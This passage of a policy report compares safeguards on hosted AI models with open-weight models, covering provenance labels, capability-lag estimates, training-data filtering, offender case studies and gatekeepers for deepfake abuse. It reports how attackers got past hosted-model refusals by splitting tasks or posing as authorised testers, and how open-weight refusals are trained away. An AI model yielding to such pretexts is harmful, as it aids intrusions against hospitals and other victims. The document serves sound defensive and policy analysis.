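IPTC and the Microsoft team disagree about unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. IPTC recommends that generators fill in its unsigned field as well as attaching a signed manifest, so that platforms have two chances to find a mark. Young and colleagues worry that platforms will show manipulated unsigned information. Each has a stake in the method it favours, since IPTC maintains the field and Microsoft helped to create C2PA. For casual AI images, IPTC's advice would immediately increase the share that is labelled,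 and few people have a motive to add a false AI label to their own photographs. But unsigned metadata is poor evidence that a photograph came from a camera, because a forger would have a strong motive to fake it. Platforms could use both signed and unsigned marks if they displayed them differently.

### What a missing mark means

Indicator's March audit gives a rough idea of how little evidence a missing label provides that a picture is genuine. Instagram labelled 14% of the AI images. If every AI image began with a mark and platforms never labelled a genuine photograph by mistake, a missing label on Instagram would multiply the odds that a picture was AI-generated by 0.86, because 86% of AI images and all genuine photographs would appear without one. At LinkedIn's labelling rate, the multiplier would be 0.33.

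If a quarter of the pictures in a feed were AI-generated, about 22% of the unlabelled pictures would still be AI-generated at Instagram's labelling rate, and about 10% at LinkedIn's. Both figures assume that every generator adds a mark, so the actual percentages would be higher. Viewers can learn almost nothing from a missing label when the picture comes from someone who deliberately avoids marks.

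Seeing "made with AI" on some pictures may make viewers more likely to assume that the rest are real, much as people took the browser padlock as proof that a site was honest. The sponsor of SB 1000 argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, and the bill removed a requirement for generators to offer users a visible label. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for people to learn where content came from. Both arguments are reasonable. A label that names the tool gives viewers useful information about that picture. A platform that wants to avoid false reassurance could also say, on unlabelled pictures, that it found no information about their origin.

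Many genuine photographs will also lack marks for a long time. Most existing cameras cannot sign photographs, and people may remove metadata to protect themselves, since it can include the exact location of a picture. Young and colleagues therefore warn against discrediting legitimate unsigned photographs as signed ones become more common. Labels can also mislead when they are present. Disability Rights California told legislators that people who cannot speak may use an AI voice for everyday conversation, and that an AI label could misrepresent their own words as synthetic. Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts tools designed mainly for this purpose.

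### Detecting AI music without a mark

A platform can also look for signs of AI in the content itself, which doesn't require the generator to add a mark. Deezer, a music streaming service, does this with uploaded tracks. It has reported receiving tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day, which it labels and leaves out of its recommendations.

AI-generated tracks account for a small share of streams, and Deezer has found that most of those streams are fraudulent. Fraudsters can use software to play their own tracks repeatedly and collect royalties. Much of the harm therefore falls on other musicians, whether or not listeners are deceived. Deezer can act against this fraud without knowing who made a track or persuading an AI company to mark it.

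Deezer is in a strong position to check tracks because every track passes through its systems before anyone can play it there. Its penalty is also mild. A misclassified song loses recommendations but stays on the service, so Deezer can tolerate some mistakes that would be unacceptable if it deleted tracks.

The daily total includes only tracks that Deezer's software recognises, so it doesn't measure how many the software misses. It also excludes songs that combine AI with human performance. A new generator may leave different traces in the sound, and Deezer would have to update its software to find them. Deezer's label applies only on Deezer, so another streaming service that receives the same track has to detect it again.

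## Safeguards on hosted models when open-weight models exist

The safeguards on hosted models do not apply to downloaded copies of open-weight models. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). The gap in hacking ability was six to seven months, according to an October estimate. Offenders have used both kinds, and their choice seems to depend on how capable a model the crime needs.

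### One request to a hosted model

Suppose a criminal wants a hosted model to help write ransomware. The provider may first check who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. When the request arrives, an input filter, usually a smaller model, can block it before it reaches the main model. The main model may also refuse the request, as its developer trained it to do. If it starts to answer, an output filter can cut the answer off.

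A careful criminal will split the job into pieces that look innocent. Providers therefore also monitor each account for patterns across many conversations and ban accounts that look malicious. If a trick gets past these safeguards, the provider can retrain its filters to block it for everyone at once.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Provider can demand identity or registration | None once the file is public |
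| Input and output filters | Run on every request | Run only if the user installs them |
| Refusal training | Backed up by the other safeguards | Present at first, but may not last |
| Monitoring and bans | Provider sees the use and can end it | Nobody else sees the use |
| Later fixes | Reach every user | Old copies stay as they were |

Filters can work well. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a Claude model with 10,000 prompts designed to trick it into helping with weapons, such as chemical and biological ones. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%.

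The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had examined. But the work was getting harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

Anyone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away. NIST (2026) says that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, resisted trick prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that users who host it themselves can still get around its safeguards. Often they don't need to get around them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

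Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never defeated those on Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can also filter requests and ban users, but a banned user can switch to another host or rent a machine to run the model themselves.

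### How far behind open-weight models are

The three-month figure comes from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

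The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. The lag on release day also varies a lot. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true technical lead longer.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same idea to hacking, with a different index. Epoch AI, the research group that published the analysis, combines test results into a single capability score and has a version for cyber tasks. The top open-weight model on the cyber version, GLM-5.3, had a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch published the analysis a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the choice of model, rather than anything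 special about hacking, may explain part of the difference between three months and six or seven.

Other evaluators give different figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The attack had 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

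| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |

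CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, estimated an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, well above the four-month average that Epoch AI found for the leading open-weight models. The difference may be partly due to the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag a user would notice on an unfamiliar task.

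AISI's own measurements suggest that the gap in hacking has narrowed, since AISI put it at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. That trend may not continue. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the closed models with the biggest recent jumps in hacking ability, came out in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

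These figures describe the best open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times more than a good gaming graphics card holds. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer hardware match the best closed models within a year. An offender who insists on complete privacy and can't afford servers is therefore limited to models that are up to a year behind the best closed ones.

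Someone willing to rent machines faces no such limit, and running costs are not much of an obstacle. At advertised prices, AISI's long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. An attacker who can afford a hosted model can usually afford an open-weight one, though it will be a few months behind and somewhat less convenient to use.

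### What defenders can do with a few months

A delay protects people only if someone uses the extra time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which can build complete software exploits on its own, and gave access only to trusted organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as similarly capable, arrived about five months after the announcement.

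GLM-5.3 is probably still weaker than the leading closed models. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, had it attempt 13 multi-stage cyberattacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best recorded result for an open-weight model, but the leading closed models did better.

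After a flaw is found, the software's maker still has to write a fix and users have to install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the time between those two steps in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, so anyone can sometimes see a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 these fixes, and it worked out what they repaired and produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A person could have lost files and stored passwords just by opening a malicious web page.

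This changes what defenders should do with a head start. If they use it to find thousands of flaws and then fix them slowly, the published fixes show attackers with open-weight models where to look. Five months is enough time to update a browser, but it helps much less with a hospital device or factory controller that nobody has updated in years.

The delay before open-weight models catch up with hosted ones helps most when defenders can use the stronger model to fix a weakness before attackers get a comparable one. Other harms involve no weakness that can be patched. If someone makes a fake sexual image of a colleague, it helps the colleague little that the image tool is six months behind the best. A delay also does little to prevent scam letters, because older models already write them fluently.

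Z.ai tried a small version of the same approach. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks might be enough to find some serious flaws, but it is a short time to fix them and get the fixes to users.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

A developer that publishes weights can try to leave dangerous skills out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after its engineers noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as they trained it further. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data added midway through training and in the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept ordinary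 coding tasks.

Moonshot then gave different models recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, and counted how many flaws the models could turn into working exploits within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
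| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. It would make little practical difference to an attacker, who would have to try about 12 flaws of this kind instead of 11 to get ten working exploits.

An attacker could also choose DeepSeek's model, which did better on Moonshot's own test. Moonshot is like a phone company that signs its calls while its competitors do not. But its stated aim was only to keep open weights from pushing the limits of hacking ability. By its own figures it achieved this, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one did not. Moonshot chose and ran the test, however, and the figures don't cover what the released model could do after further training.

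According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, so removing material from the later training stages could not erase what K3 had already learned.

### Filtering from the start

Researchers have had better results when they filtered the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from a body of text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it.

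Anthropic researchers reported a smaller effect in August 2025. When they filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to a baseline of random guessing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although their models were far smaller than Kimi.

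O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering doesn't stop a model from using a fact it never learned if a user supplies it, for instance by pasting in a document or letting the model search the web. Filtering therefore protects best where the information is hard to find.

Filtering training data also works better for some subjects than others. A developer can cut out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. But hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, because knowing why code fails also means knowing how to make it fail. This may be why Moonshot's removal reduced the model's ability so little. Stricter filtering would probably have hurt the coding skills that Moonshot was selling.

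Attempts to make refusals permanent have been less successful. In 2024 Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented a training method intended to keep safeguards in place through thousands of steps of retraining by an attacker. Qi, Wei and colleagues then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat this method and others like it. The developer of an open-weight model can test only the attacks it thinks of, and unlike a hosted provider, it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

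Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as harmful as its researchers could make it in biology and hacking. That version was still weaker than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. This kind of test does not make the weights safer, but the developer can use it to estimate, before release, how harmful an attacker could make the model.

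### Which models offenders have used

Hosted providers regularly catch serious criminals, which they would be expected to do only rarely if offenders moved freely to open-weight models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work.

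In both cases the attackers faced safeguards and had free alternatives, so the cases are a rough test of whether safeguards drive attackers to other models. The state-sponsored group stayed with Claude. It claimed to be a security firm carrying out authorised tests, and divided the attack into small tasks. Google described a similar case in November 2025, in which its Gemini model refused a China-linked hacker but helped after the hacker claimed to be in a hacking competition. These attackers apparently found it easier to deceive a hosted model than to switch to a weaker one.

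Some people have stolen access to hosted models. In early 2025 Microsoft sued members of a group that had used customers' stolen credentials to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, then sold the access to people who made sexual images of celebrities. Some criminals also sell "uncensored" chatbots that secretly run on hosted models. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that one product sold as WormGPT ran on xAI's Grok, and another was built on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

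Some people who misuse hosted models have also turned to open-weight ones. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to fix the code of a social media surveillance tool, which seemed to run on Meta's open-weight Llama. In October 2025, OpenAI described hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing messages and were looking into DeepSeek to automate more of their work. These people used each kind of model for the part of the job it suited, rather than replacing one with the other.

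Google's November report also covered malware that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. The malware used an open-weight Qwen model to write its commands as it ran. The model was far too large to include in the malware, so the malware reached it through Hugging Face, a company that distributes and hosts models. A host could in principle have blocked those requests, even though the model was open-weight.

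Offenders who make sexual abuse imagery of children with AI have strong reasons to avoid a company's servers, and they don't need the best available model. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, reported in 2023 that offenders mainly discussed Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and could work offline with no chance of detection. In July 2025 it said that the most realistic videos seemed to come from freely available models that offenders had trained further on real abuse material. The IWF confirmed 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

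Some of this material also comes from hosted tools. In January 2026 the IWF found criminal images of girls on a dark web forum. The images seemed to have been made with Grok, whose image tool had weak restrictions. The wider episode is some of the best evidence about casual misuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, before its owner tightened the rules. Open-weight tools that could do the same had existed for years, but many people evidently did not make such images until a hosted tool made it easy.

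All of this evidence has a serious bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google see only the people who use their own models, so their reports miss anyone who downloaded an open-weight model and never opened an account. The IWF sees the images but usually has to infer which tool made them. None of these sources can show what share of offenders use each kind of model. To measure displacement properly, investigators would have to track what people did after a ban, and the published reports rarely include this.

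The evidence from the hacking cases also comes mostly from a time when hackers had more reason to stay on hosted models. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4.5. By AISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 roughly equalled Opus 4.5 on a simulated network attack. A group that wanted to repeat the campaign could now probably do so with a downloaded model, and no provider could close its account. Saxe makes this argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, and expects privately run agents to help criminals at many stages of an attack at once.

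### Whether hosted safeguards are still worth having

One argument against safeguards on hosted models is that once anyone can download a model with a given skill, a hosted provider cannot keep that skill from a determined attacker by refusing to help. Refusing only inconveniences the provider's own users, many of whom are defenders asking the same questions for honest reasons. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model as strong as Claude Mythos 5 on their desk. It calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants the effort to go into securing government and company systems.

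Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn 2026 that the predicted disaster had not come, since GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage. He concluded that even a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a catastrophe. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it. He notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal with the Firefox exploit, for example, would still need to get victims to a malicious page.

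Black October does not settle the question, because defenders with hosted models were searching for flaws at the same time. A flaw they report counts as a disclosure, as does one that criminals have used. Counts of break-ins, with some record of the tools used, would be more informative.

The case for safeguards on hosted models rests on the people who don't switch to open-weight models, since a capability can't be withdrawn once it has been downloaded. The Grok episode suggests that many casual misusers don't switch, and the extortion and espionage cases show that some professionals haven't either. Each of those professionals also left records with a company that could warn the victims and alert the authorities. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no such records, so investigators benefit when offenders stay on hosted models.

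Also, the argument that safeguards are pointless applies only to what open-weight models can already do. Hosted models have stayed months ahead, and during those months users can't avoid the leading model's safeguards by downloading an equivalent model. This is a reason for strict checks on the newest abilities and looser ones on abilities that have become common. Registration for the models most capable of developing exploits works roughly this way, because registered security teams can get help that anonymous users cannot.

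Restricting open weights instead would also have drawbacks. AISI considers the release of a dangerous model's weights a lasting and irreversible risk, but it also lists benefits of open weights. Organisations can run open-weight models without sending data to a provider, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people whom commercial providers serve badly, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

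Moonshot also claims that open models improve security by letting small teams check old code that rarely gets a professional review. This is plausible, and the Firefox experiment supports it indirectly, since a model that can exploit a flaw for $1,000 can also help a volunteer find one. But the volunteer has to repair every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

Most of these benefits do not depend on having the strongest hacking model. The cassava app, for example, runs on a model small enough for a phone. A government could therefore ask developers to test only the few open-weight models near the leading edge, using methods such as OpenAI's deliberate worst-case training. It would have to ask before release, because neither the government nor the developer can recall the copies afterwards.

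## What the rollouts share and where AI differs

Caller ID signing, email authentication and HTTPS all spread slowly, and most senders did only as much as the law or the receiving side required. Several kinds of companies could place similar requirements on AI users. But none of them stands between everyone who misuses AI and every victim, as a browser stands between a website and its visitors.

### The three rollouts side by side

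| | Caller ID signing | Email (DMARC) | HTTPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from standard to majority use | About 8 (2018 to 2026), for calls that arrive signed | At most 13 (2012 to 2025), for popular domains with a record | More than 10 (before 2006 to 2016), for desktop page loads in Chrome |
| Who bore the cost | Phone companies | Domain owners | Website owners, until free certificates arrived in 2015 |
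| Who could refuse unprotected traffic | Phone companies along the route | Mailbox providers | Browser makers |
| What the rule demanded | A signature on calls over IP | Authenticated bulk mail and a DMARC record, even one set to "none" | No general rule; browsers withheld features, then added a label and a permission prompt |
| What stayed uncovered | Calls over non-IP links, many calls from abroad | Domains with no record or a policy of "none"; lookalike domains; hijacked accounts | Up to about 3% of public page loads, and many private addresses |
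| How attackers responded | Rented real numbers and used careless or complicit phone companies | Used lookalike domains, hijacked accounts and badly configured relays | Got certificates for phishing sites |

The time spans are only roughly comparable, because adoption is measured in calls for caller ID, domains for email and page loads for HTTPS. Email looks slower when measured by the share of domains that enforce a DMARC policy, which matters most to a forger. Fourteen years after DMARC's release, only about one in five of the top million domains enforced one. HTTPS also looks slower if every site counts equally, because small sites adopted it later than busy ones.

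In each case, much of the benefit went to people other than the adopter. A phone company that signs its calls mainly helps other companies' customers. A bank that adopts a "reject" policy risks losing some of its own mail to protect people from forgeries. HTTPS is the only one of the three where someone other than the adopter took over much of the cost, and it came closest to full coverage.

### Why early adopters gain so little

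Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, give each user a cost of adopting a security technology and a benefit that can grow as others adopt it. If the benefit to the first adopters is below their cost, nobody starts, even when everyone would gain by adopting together. One of the benefit curves they use is:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

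Here x is the share of users who have adopted, and M is the benefit to each user once everyone has. If M is 3 and adoption costs 1, the benefit exceeds the cost once about 9% of users have adopted. From then on, others have a reason to join without outside pressure.

Authentication is harder to start. Until everyone adopts it, the receiver of an unsigned message cannot tell a forgery from an honest message whose sender does not sign. Accepting both kinds removes the main benefit of signatures, while rejecting both cuts the receiver off from honest non-adopters. Ozment and Schechter therefore add the cost of losing that contact. If it would be 3 with no other adopters and shrinks in proportion as people join, the condition in the example becomes:

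ln(1 + Qx) > 1 + 3(1 − x)

Refusing unsigned messages is now worthwhile only after about 53% of users have adopted signing. The values behind this threshold are invented, but the example shows how the need to keep in touch with non-adopters can move the tipping point from a small minority of users to a majority.

American phone companies still face this problem. If about 3.5% of unsigned calls are robocalls, as the TransNexus figures for August 2026 suggest, a company that blocked every unsigned call would stop about 28 other calls for each robocall.

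Ozment and Schechter propose a secure way to find out which senders have adopted signing. The receiver can then reject unsigned messages from those senders and keep accepting them from everyone else. DMARC policies and HSTS instructions work on this principle.

An unmarked picture gives no such clue, because nothing in it shows which tool should have marked it. A news publisher could promise to sign all its photographs, and viewers could then distrust any unsigned picture attributed to that publisher. This would protect the publisher's name, much as DMARC protects a domain, but would not help with pictures that have no stated source.

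Misuse safeguards on hosted models are easier to start, because a company's filters work on its own servers whatever its competitors do. Ozment and Schechter describe a similar advantage for SSH, a secure way to log in to remote computers, which organisations could use internally without waiting for anyone else. The difficulty for hosted models comes later, when a refused user looks for a provider with weaker safeguards.

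### Which lever did most

Demands by large receivers did the most to spread these safeguards, followed by free tools, then legal mandates on senders, then visible warnings. This ranking is a judgement based on three cases in which several of these factors operated at once, and a different measure of success could change the order.

Google and Yahoo's rules reached domain owners in every country without a new law, and DMARC records then spread much faster. Browser makers made a similar demand when they reserved new features for HTTPS sites. Such demands work because a few companies control access to so many users, and in email that control is growing. Berezin found that 44.6% of popular domains that receive mail ran their own mail server in 2016, but 22.4% did in July 2026.

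Free tools helped small websites most, especially when a hosting company turned on HTTPS for its customers. They rank below receivers' demands because Let's Encrypt's free certificates protected only a small share of connections to busy sites.

The American law probably accounts for most caller ID signing, since a company that signs early gets little in return. It ranks third because it required companies to sign but let unsigned calls through, and exempted the old links that remove signatures. Mandates work better when the government controls the organisations that must comply, as with its order that federal agencies adopt DMARC. France combined its mandate with blocking, so French coverage figures would be a good test of this ranking.

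Warnings rank last because they came late and work only while they are rare.

This ranking suggests that adoption rises when receivers penalise unprotected traffic, but some of the evidence does not fit. HTTPS passed half of desktop page loads before Chrome labelled any page. Seven large American carriers signed 85% of the calls between them in 2023, although no rule required them to block unsigned calls. Penalising one group may also fail to increase adoption among others. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates in 2006, when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

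DMARC is the most serious counterexample. Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules "demonstrably did not" move domains from publishing a policy to enforcing it. But the rules never penalised a policy of "none". The evidence supports the narrower claim that a penalty can make senders act quickly, but they usually do only what they must to avoid it.

### Who could refuse AI misuse

Five kinds of company could act as gatekeepers for AI, and each sees only part of the misuse.

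| Possible gatekeeper | What it can refuse | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Social platforms | Posts, accounts and adverts | Files that people share elsewhere; the origin of a picture without a mark |
| App stores | Apps and their updates | Tools that run as websites; what an app's own servers do |
| Cloud and network companies | Hosting, delivery of web pages, sign-in services | Models on home computers; often, the purpose of work on a rented machine |
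| Model-download sites | Model files and the accounts that upload them | What people do with a file after downloading it |
| Payment firms | Card payments to a seller | Free tools and payments in cryptocurrency |

The best evidence of what they can do comes from sexual deepfakes, where campaigners and officials have pressured all five. Much of it concerns "nudifiers", which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the companies this trade depends on. An audit of 85 nudifier websites found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 used Google's sign-in service.

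App stores have acted against nudify apps, but late. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. They had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had also threatened to remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes. A store can pressure a large company this way, but most nudifiers in the audit could keep running their websites without an app.

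Infrastructure companies can do more damage to a site. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, had over 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025. It said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn service and that it had lost too much data to continue. Other sites have kept their suppliers. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still available in Germany and Italy on 2 December, the day the ban took effect. They relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

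Pressure from payment firms has changed the policies of whole sites. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025, partly because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It also lost its card processor that May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. Tensor.Art, a similar site, then restricted sexual and celebrity models under the same pressure. Card companies can also put pressure on nudifiers, a trade that *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimates is worth up to $36 million a year. But six of the ten sites in the December test produced a nude image for free.

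Model-download sites can remove a file, but users may upload it again elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users re-uploaded models to Hugging Face after Civitai's ban. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that these models broke Hugging Face's own rules.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 image models across eight sites that their makers advertised for uses the main download sites prohibit or restrict. This total counts versions and copies separately. Most of the models were for sexual content, and many copied protected characters. CivArchive, which indexes models from other sites and publishes no content policy, still offered 997 that Civitai had removed.

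CivArchive stores few of these files itself. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could disrupt much of this archive by acting against those accounts. Finding the accounts takes some work, because 62% of the repositories had no description of their contents.

Checking a few companies is usually easier than checking all their customers. The FCC makes this argument about phone calls, since about 10,900 providers serve 471 million American phone connections. But the companies may earn money from the traffic they are supposed to refuse. Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, told the agency that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity." App stores, advertising platforms and payment firms have a similar conflict when they take a share of a nudifier's revenue.

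American law puts little pressure on most of these companies. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires public platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* examined 63 state laws on the subject and found only five that explicitly target technology companies. Most target the people who make or share the images.

The best gatekeeper depends on the misuse. Social platforms are best placed to deal with deceptive pictures meant for the public, because they handle the posts. Payment and infrastructure companies have more power over commercial nudifiers. Cloud companies come closest to being gatekeepers for hacking with the largest open-weight models, because few attackers own enough hardware to run them. However, an attack and an authorised security test can look alike to a cloud company.

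### Where the comparison breaks down

A phone call must cross some company's network, while a downloaded model can run entirely on its user's computer. The usual reply is that platforms can still act when someone distributes fake media. This is a good answer for a fake news photograph that needs millions of viewers, but a weaker one for blackmail, where the offender may send one picture in a private message. It fails when the offender needs only the model's answer, such as instructions for making a poison.

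Nobody can recall released model weights the way phone companies can retire their old links. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that models downloaded before Civitai's ban may remain on users' computers or circulate privately. Old models can also stay useful for years. About a fifth of the models that Wang and colleagues found were built on the early Stable Diffusion versions from 2022.

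The practical difference is smaller than it sounds in the short term, because phone companies have been slow to replace old links, but it grows with time. Replacing a link closes that route for every caller, whereas releasing a safer model leaves all the old copies in use. For hacking, though, old weights become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws those models can find.

Authentication and misuse safeguards also involve different kinds of decision. A browser can calculate whether a certificate is valid for a domain, but a filter has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and whether a request is harmful may depend on who is making it. Provenance marks are closer to authentication, because checking them only involves testing whether a valid mark is present.

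With nudifiers, even checking the content is not enough, because the EU ban depends on whether the person in the picture consented, which a filter cannot detect. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box or dismiss a warning. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid using a real person's picture without consent, and none rejected it because of its content. They suggest that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process images or a legal way to test them with real photographs donated for the purpose.

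This difference has narrowed. Registration for the most capable hacking models adds an identity check to the judgement about content, and phone companies now also use call patterns to judge whether a signed call is likely to be unwanted.

The last difference is how much harm a single success can do. A robocaller needs thousands of calls to find a few victims, so a safeguard that stops half the calls prevents much of the harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may need a model's help only once, so a filter that stops most attempts could still fail to prevent the harm.

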